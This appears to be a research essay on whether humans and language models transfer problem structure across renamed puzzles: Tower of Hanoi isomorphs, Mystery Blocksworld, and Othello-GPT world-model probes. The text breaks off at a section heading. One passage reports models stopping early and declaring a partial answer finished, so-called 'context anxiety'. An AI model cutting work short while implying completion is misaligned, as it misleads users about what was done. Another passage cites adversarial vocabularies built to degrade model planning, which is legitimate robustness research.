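Kotovsky and his colleagues attributed the difference in difficulty between the Move and Change problems to memory load. To check a move in the Move problem, a person compares the sizes of two globes. This takes longer when different monsters hold the globes than when one monster holds both, because the person has to remember one globe while looking at the other. In the Change problem, the person must imagine the globe at its new size before making the comparison. When the experimenters briefly showed people single moves and asked whether they were legal, people took longer the more things they had to picture.

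The extra time per move was too short to explain the huge differences in solution time. Kotovsky and Kushmerick explained the differences by dividing people's progress into two phases. In the first, which took up most of the session, people moved slowly and ended as far from the goal as they had started. They then finished in about a minute, at much the same speed whichever version they had. The pauses between the final moves suggest that people were now planning two moves at a time, one to clear the way and one to use the gap. Earlier, the rules had taken up so much memory that they couldn't plan two moves ahead. In Kotovsky and Kushmerick's computer model, memory holds about five items. The last two rules in the table initially take up three and four items in the Move problem and four and five in the Change problem, and each can shrink to one after the solver breaks it and reads it again.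 On this account, the disguise mainly makes the new rules harder to encode and keep in memory, and matters little once people know them well.

A second explanation is that some versions are harder because their objects enforce fewer of the rules. Zhang and Norman (1994), in *Representations in Distributed Cognitive Tasks*, distinguish rules that people have to memorize from rules built into the physical set-up. With disks, people don't need to remember that only the top one can move, because the peg prevents any other move. In their version about a waitress and coffee, breaking one of the rules would spill the coffee. Nothing physical enforces the monsters' etiquette, so people have to remember it. Gunzelmann and Blessing (2000), in *Why Are Some Problems Easy?*, found the order of difficulty that this explanation predicts. Of their three isomorphs, the Move problem was the hardest, since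 people had to learn all its rules explicitly, followed by a puzzle about stripping paint and then the disk version.

Lewis and Spoor favor a third explanation, the everyday meaning of the action. They argue that people know what happens when something moves, but struggle to imagine the states a change in size would produce because solid objects don't normally change size. In an earlier experiment by Kotovsky and colleagues, inflating real balloons through valves had done little to help beginners, which suggested to Lewis and Spoor that remembering the current state was not the difficulty. They then let people change the globes by clicking on a screen. Ten people who used the screen and had to complete an unbroken legal solution averaged 23 minutes, compared with 42 minutes for six people using pencil and paper. But the screen also removed the need to imagine a globe at its new size, the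 load that Kotovsky and Kushmerick describe, so the result fits both explanations.

### What people carry over

Nayigizente and Richard (2000), in *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem*, trained people on a Move problem and then gave them one of three Change problems. The training made no difference on the first trial of the new problem, but a benefit developed gradually and was clear by the third. Nayigizente and Richard suggest that people had mainly learned the order in which to pursue subgoals, and had to relearn that order in the new problem's terms. To apply it immediately, they would have needed to understand the role each feature of the story played in the problem's structure, which a few trials on one problem did not teach them.

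Their experiment went from the easier version to the harder one, although Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon had observed in 1985 that practice helps more when the harder problem comes first. But Gunzelmann and Blessing found that earlier practice on another isomorph did not help people solve the disk version faster, probably because they already solved it so quickly that there was little time to save.

In the same experiment, people solved twelve problems in each version and got faster from one version to the next, but only 2 of the 37 could accurately describe what the versions had in common. Some of that gain may have come from practice with the computer display, which was standardized across the three versions. Still, the result suggests that people can benefit from a shared structure they cannot describe. Nayigizente and Richard also found no simple relation between what people could explain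 and how well they transferred.

People who can solve one version therefore don't necessarily find the next one easy. They may have learned the structure but failed to recognize it in its new form, or what they learned may have been tied to the first story. We can't tell which from the solution times. A language model's failure on an isomorph is ambiguous in the same way, especially if the model had only one attempt. Nayigizente and Richard would have found no transfer if they had stopped after the first trial.

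### The Apple study

The best-known test of language models on the puzzle is *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), in which Apple researchers gave it to reasoning models from early 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The prompt contained the rules, a three-disk example and a request for the complete list of moves. The researchers took 25 samples for each number of disks and allowed Claude and DeepSeek-R1 up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A simulator checked every move. The solution didn't have to be the shortest, but a single illegal move made it a failure.

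Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its reasoning mode on, solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. The reasoning models began to fail badly at seven or eight disks, and their accuracy dropped to about zero at larger sizes. Around the same point they began to write less reasoning, although most were well below their token limit.

Shojaee and colleagues then added the standard recursive algorithm to the prompt, which moves all but the largest disk to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the others on top of it. The models still failed at about the same sizes, so Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding them. One objection is that the models had probably already learned this algorithm from the web, so supplying it gave them nothing new. Shojaee and colleagues respond that supplying an algorithm didn't help with a less familiar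 puzzle about swapping checkers either. But the algorithm for that puzzle tries every possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so the model still had to search for the solution.

Shojaee and colleagues always presented the Tower of Hanoi as disks and pegs, so their study measures how well models handle longer solutions, not whether they transfer the structure to a new story. Its best evidence about familiarity comes from a different puzzle, in which actors and their agents cross a river. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in a large Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by about the fourth move of an 11-move river crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains fewer examples of the larger river crossings. If so, the model's success at Tower of Hanoi may come more from the many published solutions than from a structure it could use elsewhere.

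### Output limits and scoring

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which he says Claude Opus largely wrote. He argues that the models stopped because the answers were too long to write out. One model had written that the pattern continues but that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". An automatic checker scores such an answer as a failure, just as it does an illegal move. By July 2026, the idea that models cut their work short in long contexts was known as "context anxiety", and *Lost in Context* (2026) includes a Tower of Hanoi prompt for measuring this behavior.

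Lawsen estimates ten tokens per move, so an eight-disk answer would take about 2,550 tokens, and 64,000 tokens would be enough for twelve disks. The token limit therefore can't explain failures at eight disks, as Lawsen accepts. He argues that models stop early to save space, but that alone wouldn't explain the illegal moves that Shojaee and colleagues report. The first illegal move usually comes long before the end. In the eight-disk puzzle, which needs 255 moves, it came at around move 40 or 50.

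In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues tested the length explanation by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, with each new request starting from the position it had reached. They ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. The model still struggled from about eight disks on, so length was at most part of the problem. When two copies of the model took turns instead, they struggled from four disks on. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal, so they could apparently follow the rules but had trouble choosing moves that led toward the goal.

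Lawsen also asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Nearly all the programs worked, though he ran only a few trials. The models could therefore express the recursive solution compactly, but they may have reproduced it rather than worked it out, since textbook programs for the puzzle are common. Writing a program also doesn't test whether they could keep track of the disks.

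His complaint about scoring is strongest for the river crossings. Some of the larger ones have no solution, and the original study marked models wrong for not solving them. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped those cases. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested only solvable crossings, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved some with as many as 100 pairs.

### How small slips add up

All-or-nothing scoring also makes small errors look like a sudden loss of ability. The shortest solution for N disks has 2^N − 1 moves. If a solver has the same small chance e of a slip on every move, and the slips are independent, its chance of finishing without an error is

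(1 − e)^(2^N − 1).

Ten disks need 1,023 moves, so a solver that makes an error on 0.1 per cent of moves solves the puzzle without a mistake only about 36 per cent of the time. The last column of the table uses an error rate of 0.67 per cent per move, chosen to match DeepSeek-R1's accuracy of 18.2 per cent at eight disks in the Apple study.

| Disks | Moves | Success with 0.1% slips | Success with 0.67% slips |
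| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 7 | 99% | 95% |
| 5 | 31 | 97% | 81% |
| 7 | 127 | 88% | 43% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% | 18% |
| 9 | 511 | 60% | 3% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% | 0.1% |

Each extra disk roughly squares the chance of success. A solver in the last column would fall from 43 per cent at seven disks to almost nothing at nine, the same range in which DeepSeek-R1 collapsed, even though the solver would understand the puzzle no worse at nine disks. Lawsen objects that calculations of this kind assume a solver can't notice its mistakes and adapt. A solver that caught some of its mistakes would succeed more often than the table shows.

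Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which can cause slips. When Shojaee and colleagues at Apple turned this randomness off, DeepSeek-R1 collapsed at eight disks instead of nine, so random choice of tokens is not the main cause of the collapse. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still slip when a wrong token is the most probable.

A constant slip rate fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet less well. Its first error with ten disks often came at around move 100, which suggests a rate of about 1 per cent. At that rate it would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 73 per cent of the time, but it solved it nearly every time. It probably slipped more often per move as the number of disks grew, perhaps because it had more to keep track of. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) attributes collapse on the puzzle both to local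 errors that compound and to a limit on how long a model can track the state. Compounding alone gives the smooth decline in the table, while a tracking limit would make the slip rate itself jump beyond a certain length.

Among the 2026 results, *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) comes closest to testing a disguised version. It numbers the ten disks in random order, so a disk's number no longer shows its size and a model can't simply recite a memorized solution. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew, and the curve matched a formula for accumulated small errors. This is good evidence that small errors matter even when recitation is impossible. It is a mild test of transfer, because the puzzle is still openly about disks and towers and the model only has to look up which number stands for which size.

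Qwen3-4B, a small model from 2025, lost track in a seven-disk example from *BeyondBench* (2025). It was correct up to move 22 and then illegally moved disk 5 from peg A to peg C, which the shortest solution does at move 16. It kept making illegal moves and reported after move 63 that it had finished. The shortest solution takes 127 moves. The six-disk solution takes 63, though this may be a coincidence.

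Errors do not have to prevent a solution if something outside the model catches them. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that MAKER, a system built around language models, solved the puzzle with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Without correction, a solver would need an error rate below about one in 1.5 million moves to have a better than 50 per cent chance of finishing without a mistake.

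### Telling slips from missing structure

The most direct measurement is to ask for one move at a time. In one condition of *LEAD* (2026), the model sees only the current position and gives a single move and the resulting position. The prompt already contains the best strategy, so choosing a wrong move and misstating the resulting position count as separate errors. If single moves are nearly perfect, the formula above predicts how often a full solution should succeed. A model that does much worse than predicted is probably losing track of the position or being disrupted by its own long output.

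The positions should include some outside the standard solution, which a model may have memorized. With ten disks, the puzzle has 59,049 legal positions, and the shortest solution passes through only 1,024 of them. A model that represents the puzzle's whole structure should do about as well from a randomly chosen position as from one on the standard solution.

Repeated runs also help distinguish independent slips from a gap in the solver's knowledge of the structure, because slips should be scattered while a gap should cause the same error each time. In the shortest solution, the eighth disk first moves at move 128, so a solver with a false belief about that disk could make 127 correct moves in every run and then fail. Scattered errors also explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes failed before move 50 with twelve disks but passed move 100 with ten, which Shojaee and colleagues found puzzling.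 If each move had a 1 per cent chance of a slip, 39 per cent of runs would fail before move 50 and 37 per cent would get past move 100, whatever the number of disks.

Researchers can also display the current position throughout the puzzle, as Fansher, Shah and Hélie did with people in *The Effect of Mode of Presentation on Tower of Hanoi Problem Solving*. Participants were more likely to finish when a screen showed the disks, but those who solved the puzzle in their heads used fewer moves. Finishing and choosing good moves are therefore partly separate abilities, and recording only whether participants finished would have hidden the difference.

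Short puzzles in unfamiliar words are more informative about transfer than long ones in familiar words. The three-disk Change problem takes seven moves, so a solver that slips on 0.1 per cent of moves would complete it 99 per cent of the time. If a model regularly fails it but solves the three-disk version with pegs, slips are unlikely to explain the failures. The model might still represent the structure but fail to match monsters to disks and globe sizes to pegs. Researchers can test this by giving it these correspondences. If its performance recovers, the difficulty was in encoding the new story.

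## Blocksworld with its words replaced

Researchers have already tried giving a model the correspondences between two versions of a puzzle. They used Blocksworld, a classic test for planning programs, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put down the block it is holding, stack that block on another, or unstack a block from the one beneath it. The hand must be empty before it takes a block, and nothing may be on top of the block it takes or the block it stacks onto.

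Mystery Blocksworld keeps the logic and changes the words. Suppose block C is on block A, block B is by itself on the table, and the solver has to build a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The solution in the two versions is:

| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
| --- | --- |
| Unstack C from A | Feast C from A |
| Put down C | Succumb C |
| Pick up A | Attack A |
| Stack A on C | Overcome A from C |
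| Pick up B | Attack B |
| Stack B on A | Overcome B from A |

The facts have new names too. A block with nothing on top is a "province", a block on the table is a "planet", an empty hand is "harmony", a block in the hand is in "pain", and a block "craves" the one it sits on. A solver can attack a block only if it is a province and a planet and there is harmony. Afterwards all three conditions are false, and the block is in pain.

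Mystery Blocksworld is almost a pure renaming of Blocksworld. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces prompts for both versions. The original prompt explains the rules in everyday sentences, while the Mystery prompt lists the facts that each action requires and changes. The Mystery prompt also keeps the object names "Block A" and "Block B", which partly reveals the original problem.

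*PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests, includes versions of Blocksworld puzzles with their words replaced by either misleading words or random strings. These versions are meant to show whether a model plans from the stated rules or relies on text about blocks in its training data. The replacements don't affect a conventional planning program, which doesn't use the meanings of names.

### The scores from 2023 to 2026

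Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, gave models 600 problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps to solve. These are the scores without a worked example in the prompt:

| Model | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 35% | under 1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% | |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | under 1% | |
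| o1-mini | 57% | 19% | |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% | 37% |

The first three are ordinary language models, and the last two are OpenAI's first reasoning models, from September 2024. On the Mystery version, adding a worked example raised GPT-4's score to 4.3 per cent, the best result for any ordinary model, but lowered o1-preview's from 52.8 to 41.6 per cent.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) shows GPT-4 attempting a problem in which A is on B, D is on C, and C has to end up on A. The right first move is to take D off C, but GPT-4 took A off B, which is legal but doesn't help. The worked example in its prompt began by unstacking the first pair of stacked blocks listed, which was the right move in that problem. GPT-4 may have copied the form of the example, though one answer is weak evidence.

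Valmeekam and colleagues then told GPT-4 which Blocksworld term each Mystery term stood for. It scored 10 per cent, compared with 35 per cent on the original Blocksworld. If it had lacked only this information, the two scores should have been close. But it still had to translate every fact in the problem, plan with the result and translate the plan back, and it could have made mistakes at any of these steps.

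The drop in performance from familiar to disguised problems has since shrunk a great deal in the strongest models. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) created 45 new tasks in each of eight planning domains, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. They also made a copy of every task in which random strings replaced all the names. Each model had one attempt at each task, without tools, and a program checked its plan. The paper's revised version covers the 2026 model Gemini 3.1 Pro.

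| Model | All 360 tasks, real names | All 360 tasks, random strings | 45 Blocksworld tasks, real names | 45 Blocksworld tasks, random strings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 21 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 35 | 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 34 | 31 |

The best conventional planner solved 234 tasks with either set of names. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 6 per cent fewer tasks when the names were replaced, though its reasoning was much longer. Gemini 3 Pro solved four more Blocksworld tasks with the replaced names than with the originals, but it attempted each task only once, so the difference may well be chance.

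Gemini 3.1 Pro may be drawing on solutions it saw in training, because its written reasoning consistently identifies four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, from their structure alone. But it never identifies the other four, and replacing the words leads it to solve seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognizes and from 141 to 134 in the rest. The comparison is rough because the domains differ in difficulty, but recognition can't explain most of the model's success.

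Results on the small PlanBench problems vary more. In the May 2026 version of *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0 per cent of Mystery Blocksworld problems without tools, while GPT-5.4 solved 33.3 per cent. Replacing the words is probably not GPT-5.4's main difficulty, because it solved only 21.3 per cent of tasks in another domain that kept its ordinary names. These figures come from three runs of 50 problems, graded by another language model. When that model graded the same GPT-5.4 answers to Mystery Blocksworld three times, its scores varied by 6 points.

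Deliberately misleading names can make planning harder than random strings do. In *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, Obadinma and Zhu (2026) trained a language model to choose misleading vocabularies. These cut the success of strong reasoning models by more than 70 per cent, far more than random renaming did. The best 2026 results therefore show that a model can plan under many new names, but they do not show that its planning is independent of names.

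### Twenty vocabularies for one puzzle

To find the cause of the drop, Kharlapenko and colleagues examined the internals of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model that the Chinese developer Qwen released in March 2025. They wrote 300 four-block puzzles in each of 15 disguised vocabularies, the original Mystery vocabulary and 14 new ones. QwQ-32B solved 96 per cent of the puzzles in ordinary words and 35 per cent in the original Mystery words. Its average reasoning length grew from 3,633 tokens to 16,186.

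Length alone would not produce a drop this large, although more text gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If QwQ-32B made fatal errors at the same rate per token in both versions, reasoning 4.5 times as long would lower its accuracy from 96 per cent to about 83 per cent. Some of the remaining failures may come from Kharlapenko and colleagues' limit of 24,576 tokens, which could cut off a long Mystery attempt but would rarely matter for the ordinary puzzles.

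Accuracy depended heavily on the vocabulary. Kharlapenko and colleagues later added five more vocabularies, and the table shows ten of the twenty. In this comparison, accuracy with the original Mystery words was 33 per cent.

| Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tltezi | jchntg | deesdu | xavirm | 65% |
| whisper | banish | entangle | unmask | 48% |
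| illuminate | silence | distill | divest | 47% |
| attack | succumb | overcome | feast | 33% |
| flixate | grample | chonder | sprill | 29% |
| chop | serve | season | taste | 27% |
| prosecute | acquit | testify | appeal | 14% |
| release | grasp | separate | combine | 7% |
| open | close | connect | disconnect | 5% |
| plant | harvest | nurture | prune | 5% |

Kharlapenko and colleagues conclude that words are most harmful when they belong together, as the gardening and legal words do, because their usual meanings are then harder for the model to override. The release-and-grasp vocabulary supports this especially clearly, since each word means roughly the opposite of the action it names. But the pattern has exceptions. "Connect" and "disconnect" describe stacking and unstacking quite well, yet that vocabulary is among the most harmful. The cooking words form a coherent set, but performance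 with them is about average.

The random strings are a special case, so they are weak evidence that a model does best without familiar words. QwQ-32B recognized the random-string version as Blocksworld, matched the strings to the usual actions and finished its reasoning in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that the model's training data included some version of Mystery Blocksworld, and they left the random strings out of their study of hidden states.

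The invented words, such as "flixate" and "grample", are a better test, because they have no everyday meaning and did not prompt the model to recognize the puzzle. QwQ-32B scored 29 per cent with them, only slightly above the average of 25 per cent for the 14 vocabularies of real words in the main experiment. It should have done well with the invented words if familiar meanings were the main obstacle. Replacing the ordinary words with meaningless ones lowered the score by 67 points, and the worst real words lowered it by another 24. Familiar words can hinder the model, but losing the words whose meanings fit the puzzle hinders it more.

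Other comparisons of real words with random strings disagree. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) disguised the rules of 35 games and found that dictionary words were the hardest replacement and random strings the easiest. The paper suggests that dictionary words carry meanings that conflict with the rules, while random strings are easy to tell apart. Valmeekam and colleagues found the reverse for o1-preview, which scored 52.8 per cent with the misleading Mystery words and 37.3 per cent with random strings. But they used a different prompt format for the random strings, and o1-preview may have seen the Mystery words in training, since these had been public for two years.

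### Averaging away the words

If QwQ-32B encodes every version in the same structure, then "attack", "illuminate" and "plant" should come to have similar hidden states, because each means "pick up" in its own version. To check this, Kharlapenko and colleagues took measurements at intervals through the model's written reasoning. At each point, they averaged the hidden states at recent mentions of an action word across a batch of attempts. This average is r(a, N), where a is the action and N is the vocabulary.

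This average still includes whatever the four actions in a vocabulary have in common, such as a tone of violence or of gardening. Subtracting the mean of the four leaves what distinguishes one action from the others:

c(a, N) = r(a, N) − ¼ [r(pick up, N) + r(put down, N) + r(stack, N) + r(unstack, N)]

They then averaged c(a, N) over all the vocabularies to get one vector for each action. This is meant to cancel the meanings of individual words and keep the role they share, but the cancellation is incomplete. If the leftover parts of the vectors that reflect word meanings have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, the average of 14 of them is still about 1/√14, or 27 per cent, as long as each one.

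As the reasoning went on, the vectors for the same action in different vocabularies became more alike, until their similarity leveled off at around 7,000 tokens. By then the model had usually moved from examining actions one at a time to trying to chain them together. In the deeper layers, the vectors clustered by action rather than vocabulary. They also came to resemble the vectors from ordinary Blocksworld, which suggests that QwQ-32B represents the actions in much the same way when the words are familiar.

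Kharlapenko and colleagues also found that vectors for different actions grew increasingly dissimilar, and took this as a sign that the model was actively distinguishing them. This adds little to the first finding, because the subtraction forces the four centered vectors to add up to zero. If the averaged vectors are equally long, a vector's mean similarity to the three wrong actions is always minus one-third of its similarity to the right one, so the first must fall when the second rises.

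They then gave QwQ-32B's written reasoning to its base model, Qwen2.5-32B, which lacks the extra training in reasoning. The base model's hidden states converged in almost the same way, but slightly more slowly. Yet on its own it solved none of the disguised puzzles and only 21 per cent of the ordinary ones. The shared code therefore doesn't come from the training in reasoning, and a model that forms it may still be unable to solve the puzzle. The base model could be making little use of the code, as *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found for other structures that models learn from a prompt.

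The convergence may also have a simpler explanation. In QwQ-32B's reasoning, "attack" and "illuminate" appear in similar places, such as shortly before the word for stacking, and a language model tends to give similar hidden states to words that appear in similar contexts. Any model that reads the text might therefore show the convergence without working out what the actions do. A comparison with simple counts of neighboring words would help show how much of the convergence is due to these similar contexts.

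### Putting the shared code back in

Convergence alone can't show that QwQ-32B uses the shared code, so Kharlapenko and colleagues changed the hidden states and measured the effect on accuracy. In the first experiment, they took vectors from late in the reasoning on 40 solved puzzles and added them early in the reasoning on 100 other puzzles, between tokens 1,500 and 2,500. Wherever an action or fact was mentioned, they replaced its hidden state h with a mixture,

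h′ = ⅔h + ⅓v,

where v is the refined vector for that action or fact, and then rescaled the result to the original length. If QwQ-32B spends thousands of tokens working out what the words mean, this should give it a head start.

The head start was small. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points, over 14 vocabularies. The "same vocabulary" vectors come from puzzles that use the same words, and the "averaged" vectors come from all the vocabularies together.

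| Layer | Same vocabulary | Averaged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +1.57 | +1.79 |
| 30 | +0.64 | +1.36 |
| 40 | +0.57 | +1.43 |
| 50 | +0.36 | +0.93 |

The largest average gain is fewer than two extra puzzles per hundred. Both results at layer 20 and the averaged result at layer 40 are statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.042, 0.044 and 0.021), but the table contains eight tests, and a standard correction for that would require a p-value below about 0.006. Kharlapenko and colleagues also report much larger gains for some vocabularies, such as 11 points for the original Mystery words. Those figures come from the best of the four layers for each vocabulary, and picking the best of several noisy results produces apparent gains even when there is no effect.

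The averaged vectors did better than the same-vocabulary vectors at all four layers, though by less than one point. This is what one would expect if the useful part of the vectors is a role that the vocabularies share. But the average includes the vocabulary under test, so the experiment doesn't show that vectors from other vocabularies alone would help.

In control experiments, Kharlapenko and colleagues found that mixing in random noise at layer 10 or earlier also improved accuracy. They suggest that noise helps by disrupting the everyday meanings of the words, which would fit the low scores for gardening and legal terms. If so, noise should not help with invented words like "flixate", which have no everyday meaning, but they report no interventions on that vocabulary. At layer 20 noise did not help, so the small gain from the vectors there probably depends on what they contain.

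The other control gave each action the vector of a different action, so that "attack" might receive the vector for stacking. This hurt accuracy in the middle layers, as expected if the vectors carry the actions' meanings. But from layer 30 on, the wrong vectors helped about as much as the right ones. Kharlapenko and colleagues ran this control on fewer vocabularies and call it exploratory. They suggest that the vectors for different actions share some useful structure, but the subtraction had already removed what the four have in common on average. The gain at layer 40 is therefore weak evidence that the model benefits from information about which action is which.

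### Replacing and removing the code

In a second experiment, Kharlapenko and colleagues replaced the hidden states completely. For every mention of an action or fact between tokens 2,000 and 4,000, they substituted a vector built from the averages, with no trace of the problem's own vocabulary. They compared this with a version that shuffled the same vectors among the words. Accuracy was consistently higher when each word had the right vector. Both versions disrupt the model to a similar degree and differ only in which word gets which vector, so the result is good evidence that later computation uses the shared code as information about specific actions.

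This comparison was necessary because QwQ-32B kept reasonable accuracy even when a single vector replaced all the actions. The model apparently doesn't depend much on the hidden states at these words in this stretch. It can still read the rules in the prompt and everything it wrote before token 2,000, and the replacements stop after token 4,000. Its reasoning averages around 16,000 tokens, so it has plenty of time to recover. The experiment shows that the shared code has some influence, but not that the model needs it.

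In the third experiment, they subtracted the vectors that had developed for each vocabulary by 4,000 tokens. Accuracy fell 2.9 points further than when they subtracted shuffled vectors, with a standard error of 1.06. With a narrower range of layers, the difference was 2.3 points. The 2.9-point difference is a clearer effect than most of the gains in the first experiment. Typical accuracy was about 25 per cent, so the difference amounts to roughly one in nine of the puzzles the model solved, which leaves most of its successes unaffected.

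All three interventions used one model and one puzzle, but Kharlapenko and colleagues also found the convergence in two other reasoning models and in both the base and trained versions of a fourth. No one has tested whether those models use the shared code. The code might also matter more or less in models that solve nearly all the disguised puzzles, as Gemini 3 Flash does.

### Why recognizing the puzzle isn't enough

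The hidden states in QwQ-32B are some of the best evidence that a language model can encode a renamed problem in a form that doesn't depend on the names. The model builds this encoding gradually as it writes. In the original Mystery version, the encoding plateaus at 7,000 tokens, which is less than halfway through an average attempt, so much of the remaining text is apparently planning.

A missing encoding would therefore explain only part of QwQ-32B's failures. If it were the main obstacle, supplying finished vectors at token 1,500 should have recovered much of the 60 or more points lost to the disguise, but it recovered less than two. The intervention was crude, with a one-third mixture at a single layer for a thousand tokens, so a better one might do more. However, the results with random strings also suggest that encoding is not the whole problem. The model identified those puzzles as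 Blocksworld and worked out which string stood for which action, but it solved 65 per cent of them, compared with 96 per cent in ordinary words.

The other models also had trouble planning with correspondences they knew. GPT-4 had a complete translation table but solved only a tenth of the puzzles. Obadinma and Zhu gave models misleading vocabularies and found that they still showed some understanding of the domain, but their reasoning got much worse and their plans usually failed. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gradually replaced the words for Blocksworld's facts, and one model's share of valid plans fell from 67.5 to 40.0 per cent. The model attempted every problem, but more of its actions were malformed or illegal. The malformed actions suggest that it had trouble expressing a plan in the new vocabulary, while the illegal ones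 could come from any of the four steps.

A model may also have to re-encode a renamed puzzle each time a replaced word comes up. A person who learns that "attack" means "pick up" can rewrite the puzzle in ordinary words and work from that version. A model that keeps reasoning in the Mystery words meets "attack" hundreds of times, and each time its usual meaning is available again. To test whether this causes the failures, researchers could compare hidden states in solved and failed attempts at the same puzzle. If the failed attempts never reach the shared code, or lose it before the first illegal move, the problem is in the encoding. If they hold it as well as the solved attempts do, the model is failing at search or expression.

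## Othello written in several vocabularies

A language model such as QwQ-32B has already learned everyday meanings for the words in a puzzle, and its training data may have included the disguised version. Researchers can avoid both complications by training a small network from scratch on a single game. Many have used Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the center. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's color. The trapped discs then change color, so a move also changes squares that don't appear in its written record.

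### A board the network never saw

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network, now known as Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of tokens, and each token named the square played, out of the 60 that are empty at the start. The network had to predict the next move without being given the rules or shown a board. On new games its top choice was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93 per cent for an untrained network.

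Memorized games can't explain this. Othello has four possible opening moves, and when Li and colleagues removed every game with one particular opening from the training data, the error rate rose only to 0.02 per cent. The four openings are rotations or reflections of one another, so each removed game had exact equivalents that could still appear in training. This is a mild test of transfer, because the remaining games contained all 60 tokens and different openings can lead to the same board.

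Li and colleagues then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20 per cent of squares. Small two-layer networks used as probes were wrong on 1.7 per cent at the best layer, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network. These results left open the possibility, described in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), that the probe rather than the network was computing the board.

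Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely settled the matter by labeling each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. With these labels, linear probes read up to 99.6 per cent of squares correctly. The labels suit a network that predicts moves for both players, because the same computation then works on every turn. They also explain why the first linear probes failed. A disc that is "mine" is black on Black's turns and white on White's, so a probe for color has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear function can't do.

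Both teams also changed the representation of a single square and compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Li and colleagues counted an average of 0.12 errors per position after the change, compared with 2.68 when they left the hidden state alone. Their method also worked for boards that can't arise in legal play. Nanda and colleagues got 0.10 errors just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the hidden state. The network therefore uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

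Reading the board with probes may still be less impressive than it sounds, because much of the board can be worked out from the list of moves without simulating any flips. A square is occupied if someone has played there, and the disc may still have its original color. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probes with summaries of the moves that ignore flips. It concludes that the case for a world model is strongest with the labels that Nanda and colleagues used.

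### Many local rules

A person follows a game by updating the board after every move. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT can't do this, because it would need about as many layers as a game has moves. Instead, it relies partly on many narrow rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that earlier work had found in a single neuron: if the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". The rule doesn't depend on who owned those discs, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

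Singh and colleagues tried to describe every neuron with a short decision tree about the state of the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. To test whether such neurons affect the network's predictions, the team switched off those linked to one pattern of discs that makes a move legal. For squares away from the middle of the board, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 8 per cent when a different pattern made the same move legal. The local rules clearly contribute, but in most cases the network had other ways to find the move.

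In the second half of a game, the network often computes all the legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where it completes its representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler cues may be enough by then, since few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves. Changing the represented board still changed the network's choices late in the game, so it seems to use both the board and the simpler cues.

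This is consistent with the finding that Othello-GPT represents the board, because many local rules can together produce a correct representation. But much of what the network has learned is tied to particular squares. If the squares are renamed, that learning can carry over only if the new names map to the same internal representations of the squares.

### The same games under other names

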